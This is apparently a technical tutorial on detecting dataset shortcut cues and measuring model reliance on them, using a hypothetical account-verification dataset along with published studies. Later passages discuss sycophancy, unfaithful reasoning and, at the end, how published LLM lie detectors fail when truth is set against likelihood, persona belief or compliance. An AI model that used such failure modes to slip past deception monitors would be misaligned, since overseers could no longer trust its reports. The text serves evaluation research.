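Among the 600 messages with the day first, 300 are labelled approve and 300 are labelled escalate. The other messages and both groups of records are also split evenly, so a probe given only the message or only the record can't do better than 50%. But a model that escalates whenever the two date formats differ is right every time, without checking whether the customer's details match.

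A logistic regression given both formats as separate features would also score 50%, because it can only add their effects. It needs another feature that records whether the formats differ. A stronger model could learn the combination without that feature, but if it were given the complete text, it could also score well by applying the rule. To isolate the cue, the tester can train the stronger model on formatting and other surface features from both parts, with the customers' details removed.

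Feng and colleagues found a milder example in SNLI. A version of BERT scored 70.10% when given only the hypothesis. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the first model had missed. In one such item, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". In the most similar training examples, children smile at a camera and the label is contradiction. Feng and colleagues count the noun as a cue because it looks useless to a human reader. People do tend to smile at cameras, so the word arguably provides some weak evidence, but a model that relies on it still isn't using what the premise says the boy is doing.

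### The message-only result for the account dataset

A tester fine-tunes a language model on the account dataset's messages alone, using five folds and keeping related messages in the same fold. The model gets 696 of the 1,200 held-out decisions right, an accuracy of 0.58. It scored 0.51 before fine-tuning, so the seven-point gain comes from patterns it learned in the training folds.

If the cases are independent, the upper 95% bound is about 0.60. The score is above the range expected from guessing, so the messages contain a cue. This cue is weaker than the early answers in the written reasoning, which gave an expected accuracy of 0.69.

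The word "urgent" may explain most of the result, because the rule based on that word alone gets 690 cases right. The tester can check by deleting the word from all the messages and retraining the probe. If accuracy stays near 0.58, the messages must contain other cues.

### Swapping evidence between cases

The message-only probe is a separate model, so its score doesn't reveal what a model that reads both parts would do. An evidence shuffle tests that model directly. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, measures the effect as

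ΔEvi = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with shuffled evidence.

The tester trains a model on complete cases and measures its accuracy on held-out ones. The tester then gives each held-out case the evidence from another case, keeping its question and recorded label the same. The tester repeats this with several random shuffles and averages the results. Shao used eight shuffles and recommends at least 20.

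A swap often changes the correct decision. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that the correct label for two unrelated parts is usually a default, such as "neutral" in language inference or "no answer" in reading comprehension. They checked 50 swapped cases by hand for each of ten datasets. In 92 to 100% of them, a model that used both parts should have changed its prediction.

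In the account dataset, the default is escalate, because a message will almost always conflict with someone else's record. A model that applied the rule perfectly would score 1.00 with the right records and would escalate nearly everything after the swap. Those decisions would match the recorded label in about 600 cases, so its accuracy would fall to 0.50 and ΔEvi would be 0.50. A model that scored 0.58 using only the message would make the same decisions with any record, so its ΔEvi would be 0.

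Accuracy alone can't distinguish the perfect model from one that compares only date formats. After a random swap, the formats still match in about half of the cases, so the second model's accuracy would also fall from 1.00 to 0.50. Elazar and colleagues use a measure that would separate them. They count how often the prediction changes in cases where the model did not originally choose the default label. In cases it had approved, the perfect model would switch to escalate nearly every time, while the model that compares formats would switch only about half the time.

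Deleting evidence, unlike swapping it, leaves a case with a part missing. A model trained on complete cases has never seen such a case, so Elazar and colleagues argue that its response could be a reaction to the unfamiliar input. Deletion can even improve accuracy, as it did when Brilli and Georgila removed the genetic evidence. They caution that deletion also changed the prompt's length and format, so the result doesn't show how the model used the content.

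Swapping files is informative only if the original files help predict the outcome, so it did not settle the question in their experiment. The model also did worse with another pair's file than with no file, but the files contained so little information about the outcome that losing the right one could hardly affect its performance.

To check that the set-up would detect useful evidence, the tester can plant some. Brilli and Georgila added a line that agreed with the label 95% of the time, and accuracy rose to 96.2%. When the line was unrelated to the label, accuracy was 47.9%. The model used an explicit hint, but it might still overlook evidence spread across a long file.

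### How a weak model can make evidence look irrelevant

Shao designed an artificial dataset, modelled on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, to show what a metadata check can miss. ΔEvi was 0, so the system's accuracy didn't depend on having the right evidence. The metadata score, which is the accuracy of a simple predictor that sees only metadata divided by the accuracy of the full system, was 0.643. That looks moderately reassuring because the metadata accounted for only part of the system's accuracy. Shao found no natural dataset with the same pattern.

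A ΔEvi of 0 can also mean that the model is too weak to use the evidence. Shao compared a logistic regression on word frequencies with BERT, a language model that reads the two parts together.

| Dataset | ΔEvi with logistic regression | ΔEvi with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.010 | 0.367 |
| FEVER | 0.13 | 0.681 |

A tester who had only the first result for SNLI would have concluded that the premises were irrelevant. Three other language models gave values from 0.256 to 0.295, which confirms that the premises matter. The logistic regression probably failed to detect this because it adds up the effects of separate words and can't compare two sentences. The premise alone is almost useless for predicting the label, because the crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each label from the same caption.

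The account dataset also depends on a comparison, so a logistic regression could make its records look irrelevant too. A tester who gets a value near 0 should repeat the shuffle with a stronger model before concluding that the evidence doesn't matter. A value well above 0 doesn't rule out cues. One of the language models that depended on SNLI's premises still got 59.75% of the labels right from the hypotheses alone.

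Sometimes a stronger model doesn't help because the labels are too unbalanced. Shao also tested a dataset made from real HotpotQA questions, and ΔEvi stayed at or below 0.002 with three language models. In the test set, 578 of the 600 cases had the same label, so a model could be right 96.3% of the time by always choosing it. That left little room for the evidence to improve accuracy, so the tester would need a test set with more balanced labels to find out whether the evidence matters.

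## Searching for cues nobody has listed

A partial-input probe can show that the messages reveal some decisions, but not how. A tester can look for cues that nobody has listed by having a program propose hundreds of patterns and check each one against the labels. Some of these patterns will match a label by chance.

### Proposing patterns as small programs

UNMASK, the method developed by Ravuru and Srivastava, begins with such a search. They ran it on 5,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI, in six steps:

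1. GPT-4o reads the pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. Each pattern has a description and a one-line Python test that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 patterns.
2. A program deletes exact duplicates and merges patterns with nearly identical descriptions, which left 395.
3. The program runs each test on the batch that inspired it. A second language model checks the results against the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty tests. After two rounds, 301 working tests remained.
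4. The program merges tests that are worded similarly and also pick out mostly the same pairs, which left 172.
5. A statistical test checks each pattern for an association with each label in 70% of the data, then checks the successful ones again in the other 30%.
6. The program groups patterns that tend to occur together, keeps the best one from each group and reports the top ten.

One of the final ten tests checks whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. This was true of 9.1% of the neutral pairs, and the test's odds ratio for the neutral label was 3.26.

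GPT-4o isn't given the labels. If it had them, it could pick a pattern that happened to be common among the contradictions in a batch, and testing that pattern on the same data would partly confirm a coincidence. It might also propose the real reasons for a label instead of surface patterns.

The final ten included word overlap, negation and length, three well-known kinds of cue in language inference. This is only modest evidence that the search would find unknown cues in a new dataset, because GPT-4o's training data probably included the papers that first described these cues.

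Executable tests are better than descriptions because they give the same answer every time and take very little compute to run on a whole dataset. To test how well language models could judge the patterns instead, Ravuru and Srivastava wrote ten patterns with known answers and asked three models whether each was present in 99 cases. The best model agreed with the code 93.9% of the time and the worst 79.3%. On patterns that combined two conditions or involved a negation, agreement fell to 84.8% and 58.2%. Errors of that size could hide a weak cue or create a false one.

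A test can still do something other than what its description suggests. One of the ten is described as finding contradictory absolute terms in the two sentences, but its code returns true whenever exactly one sentence contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", even if the other contains no absolute term. A reviewer should read the code as well as the description.

By default, UNMASK discards any pattern that appears in more than 90% of a label's cases, on the assumption that it is part of the label's definition. But a leak can be that common too. If every refused loan application contained the date of the refusal letter, the filter would discard that pattern, even though it would be the most serious defect in the dataset. A tester who is looking for leaks should turn this optional filter off.

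### Removing the false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the pattern has no link with the label. A tester who checks 1,000 such patterns should therefore expect about 50 false alarms. If the search also includes 50 real cues and the test flags all of them, about half of the flagged patterns will be false alarms.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the average share of false alarms on the list. It works on *p*-values, which measure how easily luck could produce an association at least as strong as the one observed:

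1. Sort the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*th smallest with 0.05 × *k*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the *p*-value is no higher than this limit, and accept the first *k* patterns.

With 1,050 patterns, the limit is about 0.00005 for the smallest *p*-value and 0.0024 for the 50th. If the 50 real cues all have tiny *p*-values, the procedure will accept them and stop soon afterwards, at a limit of about 0.0025. About 2.5 of the 1,000 useless patterns should have *p*-values that low. If there were no real cues, the list would be empty about 95% of the time, provided the tests were independent.

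Replication means testing the accepted patterns again on cases that were not used to choose them. A useless pattern has another 5% chance of passing, so replication removes about 95% of the remaining false alarms.

| Method | Useless patterns accepted, out of 1,000 | Real cues accepted, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One test at the 5% level | 50 | 50 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 2.5 | 50 |
| Replication without correction | about 2.5 | 50 |
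| Both | about 0.1 | 50 |

The two methods protect against different mistakes. The correction works only if the tester counts every pattern tried. Someone who tries length limits of 200, 250 and 300 words and reports only the best has run three tests. Replication on untouched data catches this kind of tuning even if nobody kept count.

Replication doesn't help when related cases, such as rewordings of one request, fall on both sides of the split. The tester should keep related cases on the same side, as in cross-validation.

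Real cues can also fail to replicate, a possibility the table leaves out. Suppose a word appears in 40 of the account dataset's messages, 30 of them labelled escalate, giving a *z* of 3.2. A 30% validation part would contain only about 12 of those messages, so *z* would be about 1.7, below the 1.96 needed at the 5% level. "Urgent", which appears in 180 messages, would easily pass. A pattern that fails to replicate may therefore be a real cue that is weak or uncommon, and a small dataset will produce many such cases.

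### What the search found in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. Six of the ten final patterns were mentions of religious, racial or other groups, and mentioning a group does not make a comment toxic. The top ten single words ranked by pointwise mutual information were all insults, so that ranking would have missed this cue.

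They then applied it to RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test set for reward models, which score responses and help to train other models. They ran the search separately on each of its six subsets. In every subset except Ties, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones.

| Subset | Prompts | How the builders obtained the responses | Patterns found | Example, with its odds ratio |
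|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Rejected responses answer an altered prompt | 163 | More than 300 words: rejected, 6.39 |
| Safety | 450 | One refusal and three responses that comply | 61 | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information: chosen, 161 |
| Math | 183 | Ordinary responses, checked for correctness | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step": chosen, 22.7 |
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary responses, plus some from models told to make subtle errors | 3 | Markdown section headers: chosen, 2.83 |
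| Precise instruction following | 160 | Ordinary responses, checked by a program | 0 | None |
| Ties | 102 | Responses to questions with several right answers | 195 | Names of Harry Potter houses: chosen, 3.60 |

The counts overstate the number of separate cues. In Focus, for example, "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words" are two of the 163 patterns.

Odds ratios can also mislead when reported without the underlying shares. In Focus, 82% of the responses with more than 300 words were rejected, only slightly above the 75% expected when three of every four responses are rejected. But the odds ratio of 6.39 implies that only about 42% of the shorter responses were rejected, so the useful cue is that a short response is probably the chosen one. This cue probably comes from how the dataset was built, because the builders obtained the chosen responses from the original prompts and the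 rejected ones from altered prompts.

The Safety result has the highest odds ratio. The builders made refusal the right response to every prompt in this subset, so refusal phrases should predict the choice and aren't an accidental cue. However, a reward model that always prefers an apology would score well on this subset even if it couldn't recognise when a refusal is unnecessary. Testing that ability requires prompts that should get a helpful answer.

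None of the 95 candidate patterns passed in the subset on precise instructions. Each prompt contains a constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks whether the response obeys it. The chosen and rejected responses come from the same process, which may be why they have no consistent difference in style. However, Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the same result could occur if the subset had surface cues that their tests can't express. The subset also has only 160 prompts, so the search would miss weaker cues that it could detect in Focus.

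The Harry Potter pattern shows why people have to review the list. It passed the correction and replicated, yet nobody would expect a reward model to have a general preference for the houses of wizarding schools. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute it to noise from one topic. A simpler explanation may be that the subset includes a question whose right answers are the names of the houses, just as "red" and "green" are right answers to its question about the colours of the rainbow. In that case, the pattern identifies correct answers to one question, and it could replicate because the split was stratified only by label, so answers to the same question could fall on both sides.

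The search can also return patterns that a model should use. On IMDB film reviews, all ten final patterns were opinion words such as "awesome" and "terrible", which are valid evidence of a reviewer's opinion. UNMASK's later editing stage can show whether a trained model relies on a pattern, but not whether the pattern is a valid reason for the label.

### Learning features from the text

The other main approach learns patterns from the data instead of asking a language model to guess which ones might matter. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to learn how paired responses differ. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents each input using only a few features from a larger set, which tends to make the features interpretable.

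An embedding model first converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its content. The tester then subtracts one response's list from the other's, and an autoencoder learns 32 features that describe these differences. About four features are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if the first response has more of the quality it describes and negative if the second does.

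Second, a language model describes what distinguishes the responses in five pairs with high values of a feature. Another model then judges which response in each of 300 other pairs fits the description better. The method keeps a description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Third, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the preference label:

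P(first response preferred) = σ(α + β*z* + γ*d*)

Here *z* is the value of the feature, *d* is the difference in word count, and σ converts the total into a probability. A β far from zero means the feature predicts the label after accounting for length. As in UNMASK, the method uses the labels only after the features have been created.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some of the differences in win rate, in percentage points, between responses with more of a feature and those with less.

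| Dataset | Feature of the response | Difference in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by users of a public website) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The refusal feature mostly picked out pairs in which one response correctly declined a harmful request and the other complied. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest values, the score of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on RewardBench 2's Safety subset, where guessing scores 25%. Because that subset always rewards refusal, the gain shows that the original labels had trained the model to disfavour refusals, but not that the new model refuses only when it should.

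The sustainability result resembles the Harry Potter one. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the result. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts, but a model could still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

The features captured much, but not all, of what is predictable about the labels. Their AUC averaged 0.672 over five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. They achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A short list of features from HH-RLHF would therefore leave most of the predictable signal unexplained.

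Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles that explain individual preferences. Across five datasets, 43 of their 50 top features significantly predicted the labels, against 28 of 50 for the prompting method. The prompting method missed the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena. However, many of its broader principles remained significant when both sets of features were in the same regression, so the two methods can complement each other.

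Asking a language model to read the data and report correlations is even less reliable. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, added ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. Their autoencoder recovered the planted correlations. Whether a language model given all 1,000 texts found them depended on the order of the texts. UNMASK avoids this weakness by using its language model only to propose patterns and a program to do the counting.

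### What each search cannot express

UNMASK can find only cues that a short program can test for. These include exact words, counts, lengths and comparisons between two parts of a case, so it could express the date-format cue that both partial-input probes missed. But a program can't easily recognise a condescending tone, a vague answer or one writer's general style, and Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the cues their method can't detect.

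Sparse autoencoders are better suited to tone and topic, but embeddings represent correctness poorly. This is partly why Movva and colleagues left out questions with objective answers. Their features also describe only the responses, so they can miss a cue that depends on how a response relates to its prompt. An embedding may barely reflect a single unusual character or an exact word count. With only 32 features, the autoencoder will also favour common differences over rare ones. A tester can raise that number, but more of the features will then be redundant.

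Neither search is suitable for finding a planted trigger. If a phrase appears in ten of 1,000 cases, a batch of 40 will contain it 0.4 times on average, so the proposer will rarely see it twice in the same batch. Even if the proposer suggested the phrase, a 30% validation part would hold only about three examples, too few for an association test to confirm the link after correction.

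## Measuring how far a trained model relies on a cue

A search can find many cues that predict the label, but a model trained on the data may use only some of them. To find out which it uses, a tester can edit a cue and count how many decisions change, or give the model cases where the cue points to the wrong decision.

### Shortcut sensitivity and control edits

Shortcut sensitivity is how much more often a model's decision changes when a tester edits a cue than when the tester makes a control edit:

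shortcut sensitivity = share of decisions changed by the cue edit − share changed by the control edit

The control edit alters about as much text as the cue edit but leaves the cue in place. Neither edit affects the correct decision, so a model that applied the rule would decide the same way every time. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the model on the dataset in the same way that its eventual users will.
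2. Collect cases that contain the cue, include both labels and played no part in training.
3. Make two copies of each case, one without the cue and one with a control edit.
4. Have someone who knows the rule confirm that all three versions have the same correct decision, without showing that person the model's decisions.
5. Run the model on all three versions.
6. Count how many decisions each edit changed, and subtract.

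The training method can affect a model's reliance on a cue as much as the data does. In *Belief-Sim* (2026), which simulates how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, removing a shortcut feature changed 11% of a Qwen model's decisions after full fine-tuning, but none when only the model's output layer was trained.

The control edit matters because decisions also change for reasons other than the cue. Language models often sample their answers, so the same question can get different answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often models abandon an answer after a user disagrees, then subtracted how often they changed their answers when the same conversation contained no disagreement. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers even without the disagreement, so counting every change would have wrongly attributed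 these to the user's disagreement.

Edits by a language model can also change more than the cue. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models, gives the example of a response that began with a vowel and contained typos. A language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. The fair comparison is between the two rewrites, since neither has typos, and it shows no effect of the first letter. A tester who uses a language model to edit the cue can likewise have it rewrite the edited text to restore the cue, and use the result as the control instead of the original.

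### The result for "urgent"

The model has trained on the 180 messages in the account dataset that contain the word "urgent", so the tester collects 200 new ones and applies the rule to find the correct decision for each. The tester then makes two copies of each new message, removing "urgent" from one and a neutral word of similar length from the other. The table shows how many of the model's decisions on each set of copies differ from its decisions on the originals.

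| | Control edit changes the decision | Control edit doesn't change it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing "urgent" changes the decision | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Removing "urgent" doesn't change it | 4 | 166 | 170 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

Removing "urgent" changes 15% of the decisions and the control edit changes 4%, so shortcut sensitivity is 11 percentage points. The four decisions that change under both edits cancel out, which leaves (26 − 4)/200 = 0.11. If *b* and *c* are the numbers that change under only one of the two edits, the standard error is

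√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √(30 − 22²/200)/200 = 0.026.

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 to 16 points. This assumes the 200 requests are unrelated. If some are rewordings of others, the tester should resample whole groups of rewordings, as with a probe's AUC.

If "urgent" pushes the model toward escalating, removing the word should mostly turn escalations into approvals. Similar numbers of changes in both directions would suggest that the model is unstable instead. Given the interval, the true sensitivity is very unlikely to be zero, but whether 11 points is too many depends on the limit the tester set beforehand.

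### Why most decisions survive the edit

A sensitivity of 11 points doesn't mean that the model ignores "urgent" in the other 89% of cases. The word may affect nearly every decision without being enough to reverse it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive how large the effect should be. Their formula assumes that the model has learned the training data's probabilities exactly, and that the cue is unrelated to the evidence among cases with the same label. In terms of the account dataset,

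log-odds of escalation = log-odds from the evidence alone + λ(*s*), where λ(*s*) = ln(P(*s* | escalate)/P(*s* | approve)).

Here *s* is the state of the cue, present or absent. "Urgent" appears in 135 of the 600 escalate messages (22.5%) and 45 of the 600 approve messages (7.5%), so its presence adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the log-odds and its absence adds ln(0.775/0.925) = −0.18. Removing the word should therefore lower the log-odds by 1.28, which divides the odds by 3.6, the odds ratio calculated earlier for "urgent".

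Suppose the model gives a request a 70% chance of escalation. Removing the word "urgent" would lower the chance to 39% and change the decision. A request that starts at 95% would fall only to 84%, and the model would still escalate it. Under these assumptions, removing the word reverses the decision only for requests that start between 50% and 78%.

The choice of test cases can raise or lower the measured sensitivity. Huang and Zhang asked ten models about 240 moral dilemmas, many times each, to find which ones the models answered inconsistently. A user's opposing opinion changed the answers to those dilemmas about 40 percentage points more often than it changed answers that had been the same every time. But there were so many consistently answered dilemmas that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions influenced most.

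A sample of easy cases can thus hide a model's reliance on a cue, while a sample of borderline cases can exaggerate how much that reliance matters in practice. It is best to sample cases in the proportions expected in use and report the borderline ones separately. If the model provides probabilities, the tester can also report the average change in log-odds from editing the cue, minus the change from the control edit. A result near 1.28 would match the link between the cue and the label in the data, even if few decisions changed.

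### How UNMASK confirms a cue

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this kind of test to the ten patterns their search had found in MultiNLI. They first screened the patterns using pairs that contained a pattern but had a different label from the one it predicted. All ten passed, because both BERT and RoBERTa chose the predicted label more often on those pairs than on pairs without the pattern. Pairs with and without a pattern could differ in other ways, so the researchers then edited the patterns out.

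GPT-4o wrote each edit, with instructions to remove the pattern and preserve the correct label. A Python test for the pattern checked that it was gone, and a second language model checked the label. If an edit failed either check, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as confirmed if the edits lowered the model's average probability for the predicted label by more than 3 percentage points, with a *p*-value below 0.01. Nine patterns were confirmed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten patterns, with the average fall in probability.

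| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Fall in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT only |
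| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong link in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it because the test had only 27 pairs. The researchers calculate that a test that small would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. The average fall of 7.4 points was also larger than for two of the patterns that passed for BERT. A tester should treat such a cue as unresolved and collect more cases.

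On film reviews, the edits didn't confirm that BERT relied on any of the patterns tested, which were opinion words such as "awesome". The average change in probability was only 0.26 points for the five patterns from the SST-2 dataset and 0.67 points for the eight from IMDB. A review that is still positive after the edit must contain other praise, so a competent model should still call it positive. The result therefore suggests only that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words.

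Three features of the method could make reliance look greater than it is. First, some edits change the correct label. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the label, but only 45 of the 50 from MultiNLI did. For example, replacing "never" with "rarely" can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. If a model then changes its prediction to neutral, it is correct, but the method counts the change as reliance on a cue.

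Second, when a text contains several patterns, the edit normally removes them all. On the toxic-comment dataset, edits that removed interjections along with other patterns lowered the probability BERT assigned to "toxic" by 24.3 points. When the researchers removed the interjections alone, the effect was no longer significant.

Third, the method has no control edit, so it can't separate the effect of removing the pattern from the effect of rewording the sentence. Adding one would be cheap, since generating and checking the MultiNLI edits cost about seven dollars.

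### When the edit becomes a cue

An edit meant to test a model's reasoning can itself give away the answer. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied tests of whether a set of passages contains enough evidence to answer a question. Suppose the question asks where a film's director was born. One passage says the director is Anna Berg, and another gives Anna Berg's birthplace. To create a case with insufficient evidence, a dataset builder can change the name in the second passage to Eva Lind. The passages no longer connect the film to a birthplace, but the second one now also contains an inserted name.

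*ChainCheck* separates the two changes with a version that has the edits but keeps the chain of evidence intact.

| Version | Director in first passage | Person in second passage | Chain | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anna Berg | Anna Berg | Intact | No |
| B | Eva Lind | Eva Lind | Intact | Yes |
| C | Cannot be constructed | Cannot be constructed | Broken | No |
| D | Anna Berg | Eva Lind | Broken | Yes |

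Version C would have a broken chain but no edit, which is impossible because breaking the chain in an intact case requires an edit.

The usual test compares A with D. Its score, AUC(A > D), is the share of cases in which a system rates A as better supported than D, with ties counting as half. Han and colleagues add two comparisons:

chain effect = AUC(B > D) − 0.5

edit effect = AUC(A > B) − 0.5

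The chain effect compares two versions with edits, of which only D has a broken chain. The edit effect compares two versions with intact chains, of which only B has edits. Each effect can range from −0.5 to 0.5. The researchers define chain selectivity as the chain effect minus the size of the edit effect, so it is positive if a system responds more to the broken chain than to the edits. Without version C, nobody can tell whether a broken chain would have the same effect in unedited text. The usual score is therefore not a sum of the two effects.

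The table shows three of the systems tested on 2,276 pairs built from HotpotQA. The first is a simple classifier that reads one layer of a language model's activations, and the other two are language models that answered a prompt.

| System | Usual score | Chain effect | Edit effect | Chain selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on one layer of Qwen3.8-27B | 0.995 | 0.192 | 0.432 | −0.240 |
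| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.969 | 0.321 | 0.303 | 0.018 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.859 | 0.322 | 0.046 | 0.276 |

The edits most affected the system with the highest usual score. Gemma, with the lowest, responded to the broken chain about as strongly as Qwen did, and harmless edits had little effect on it. Ranking the three systems by usual score alone would have given the opposite order.

A scorer can even do almost perfectly on the usual test without following the chain. Han and colleagues used a language model to calculate how probable the text of each passage was, one passage at a time. Inserted names made the text less probable, and this scorer reached an AUC of 0.997 on 2,214 of the pairs. Because it never compared two passages, it could not have checked whether the director in one was the person in the other.

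#### Results that changed with the test set

The researchers first tried their method on two benchmarks similar to HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The prompted Qwen model's chain selectivity was 0.139 on 122 pairs from MuSiQue and 0.163 on 295 pairs from 2WikiMultiHopQA, with both intervals above zero. On the larger HotpotQA set, it was 0.018, with an interval that included zero (−0.007 to 0.042). Every trained system also responded more to the edits than to the chain on MuSiQue, but on HotpotQA this was clear for only five of six systems.

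Many pairs in the earlier sets shared documents, so those sets contained less independent information than the same number of pairs with separate documents would. In the HotpotQA set, the researchers treated each pair as its own document group. A new test set can therefore overturn a conclusion about a model even if the method stays the same.

The number of edits can also affect the measured chain effect. Version B has two edited passages and version D has one, so a system that penalizes edits will tend to favor D, which lowers the chain effect. Han and colleagues built another broken version with a different name inserted into each passage. With this version, the classifier's chain effect on the MuSiQue pairs changed from −0.205 to 0.180, and the Qwen model's chain selectivity on HotpotQA rose from 0.018 to 0.171. A control edit should therefore match the cue edit in size.

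Their most demanding comparison used two inserted names and arranged the versions so that each edited passage appeared equally often in intact and broken chains. A scorer that rates passages one at a time gets exactly 0, and the maximum is 0.5. All 11 systems scored between 0.308 and 0.484. But a program that only checks whether two names match scored 0.5, so these results don't show that a system follows the whole chain of reasoning.

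#### An edit-only version for the account dataset

Suppose the builder of the account dataset made some escalate cases by changing the postcode in the records of approved ones. A model could learn to recognise altered records instead of conflicts between the message and the record. The tester can check for this by taking approved cases and putting the same new postcode in both the message and the record. The two still agree, so the correct decision is approve. If the model escalates many of these edited cases but approves the originals, it is reacting to the edit.

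Han and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a benchmark by editing text also publish an edit-only version and check it with a program. In 125 of their 463 MuSiQue candidates with real names, replacing the name in the first passage also changed which words that passage shared with the question, which would have introduced a second, unintended difference.

### Editing the written reasoning

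A tester can also edit the written reasoning to check whether it affects the decision. For example, if the reasoning for an account request says that the postcodes differ, the tester can change it to say that they match and let the model finish. This edit should change the decision. If the model still escalates, it probably reached its decision some other way.

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) ran this test on small models they had trained to solve arithmetic problems in two steps. For 2 × 9 − 19, the model first wrote 18 − 19 and then the answer. The researchers replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

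The result depended on how many of the training examples had errors in the intermediate step. With few errors, the models based their answers on whatever number the step contained. Above a certain error rate, they still wrote the step but learned to ignore it and calculate the answer directly from the original problem. The models were tiny and the task artificial, so the threshold can't be applied to a real dataset. But the experiment suggests that training on carelessly written reasoning could teach a model to ignore its reasoning when it makes a decision.

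To label individual cases, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, put a hint before a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by the correct answer. If a model was right with the hint and wrong without it, they counted its reasoning as a shortcut. This definition has no control, and they had selected difficult questions, so some answers probably changed by chance.

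They found that models in the shortcut cases often became confident of their answer early in the reasoning. A measure of this early confidence separated shortcut cases from the others with an AUC of 0.784 in mathematics but only 0.637 in code. This measure can help a tester decide which cases to inspect, but it is too unreliable to replace the edits.

### Testing on counter-cue cases

When a cue is hard to remove without changing the correct decision or rewriting the whole case, the tester can use counter-cue cases, where the cue points to the wrong decision. The EmoPrefer pairs whose labels contradicted the win rate are an example. A model that relies on the cue should do worse on these cases than on comparable cases without the cue.

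von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used this method on published lie detectors. Each detector is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether the model's answer is true. Its developers trained it on examples of true and false answers, but truth can coincide with other things in such data. A model that gives a true answer is usually also giving its most probable answer, for example. The researchers built test sets that opposed truth to three such concepts:

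- **Likelihood.** The prompt includes examples that reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one obeys it. If the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, the two answers are (13) and [11].

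The researchers tested eight published detectors, one of them in two versions, on Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the AUC of five of these and of a new detector they trained.

| How the detector was trained | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements of fact, in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest replies | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
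| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New detector | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

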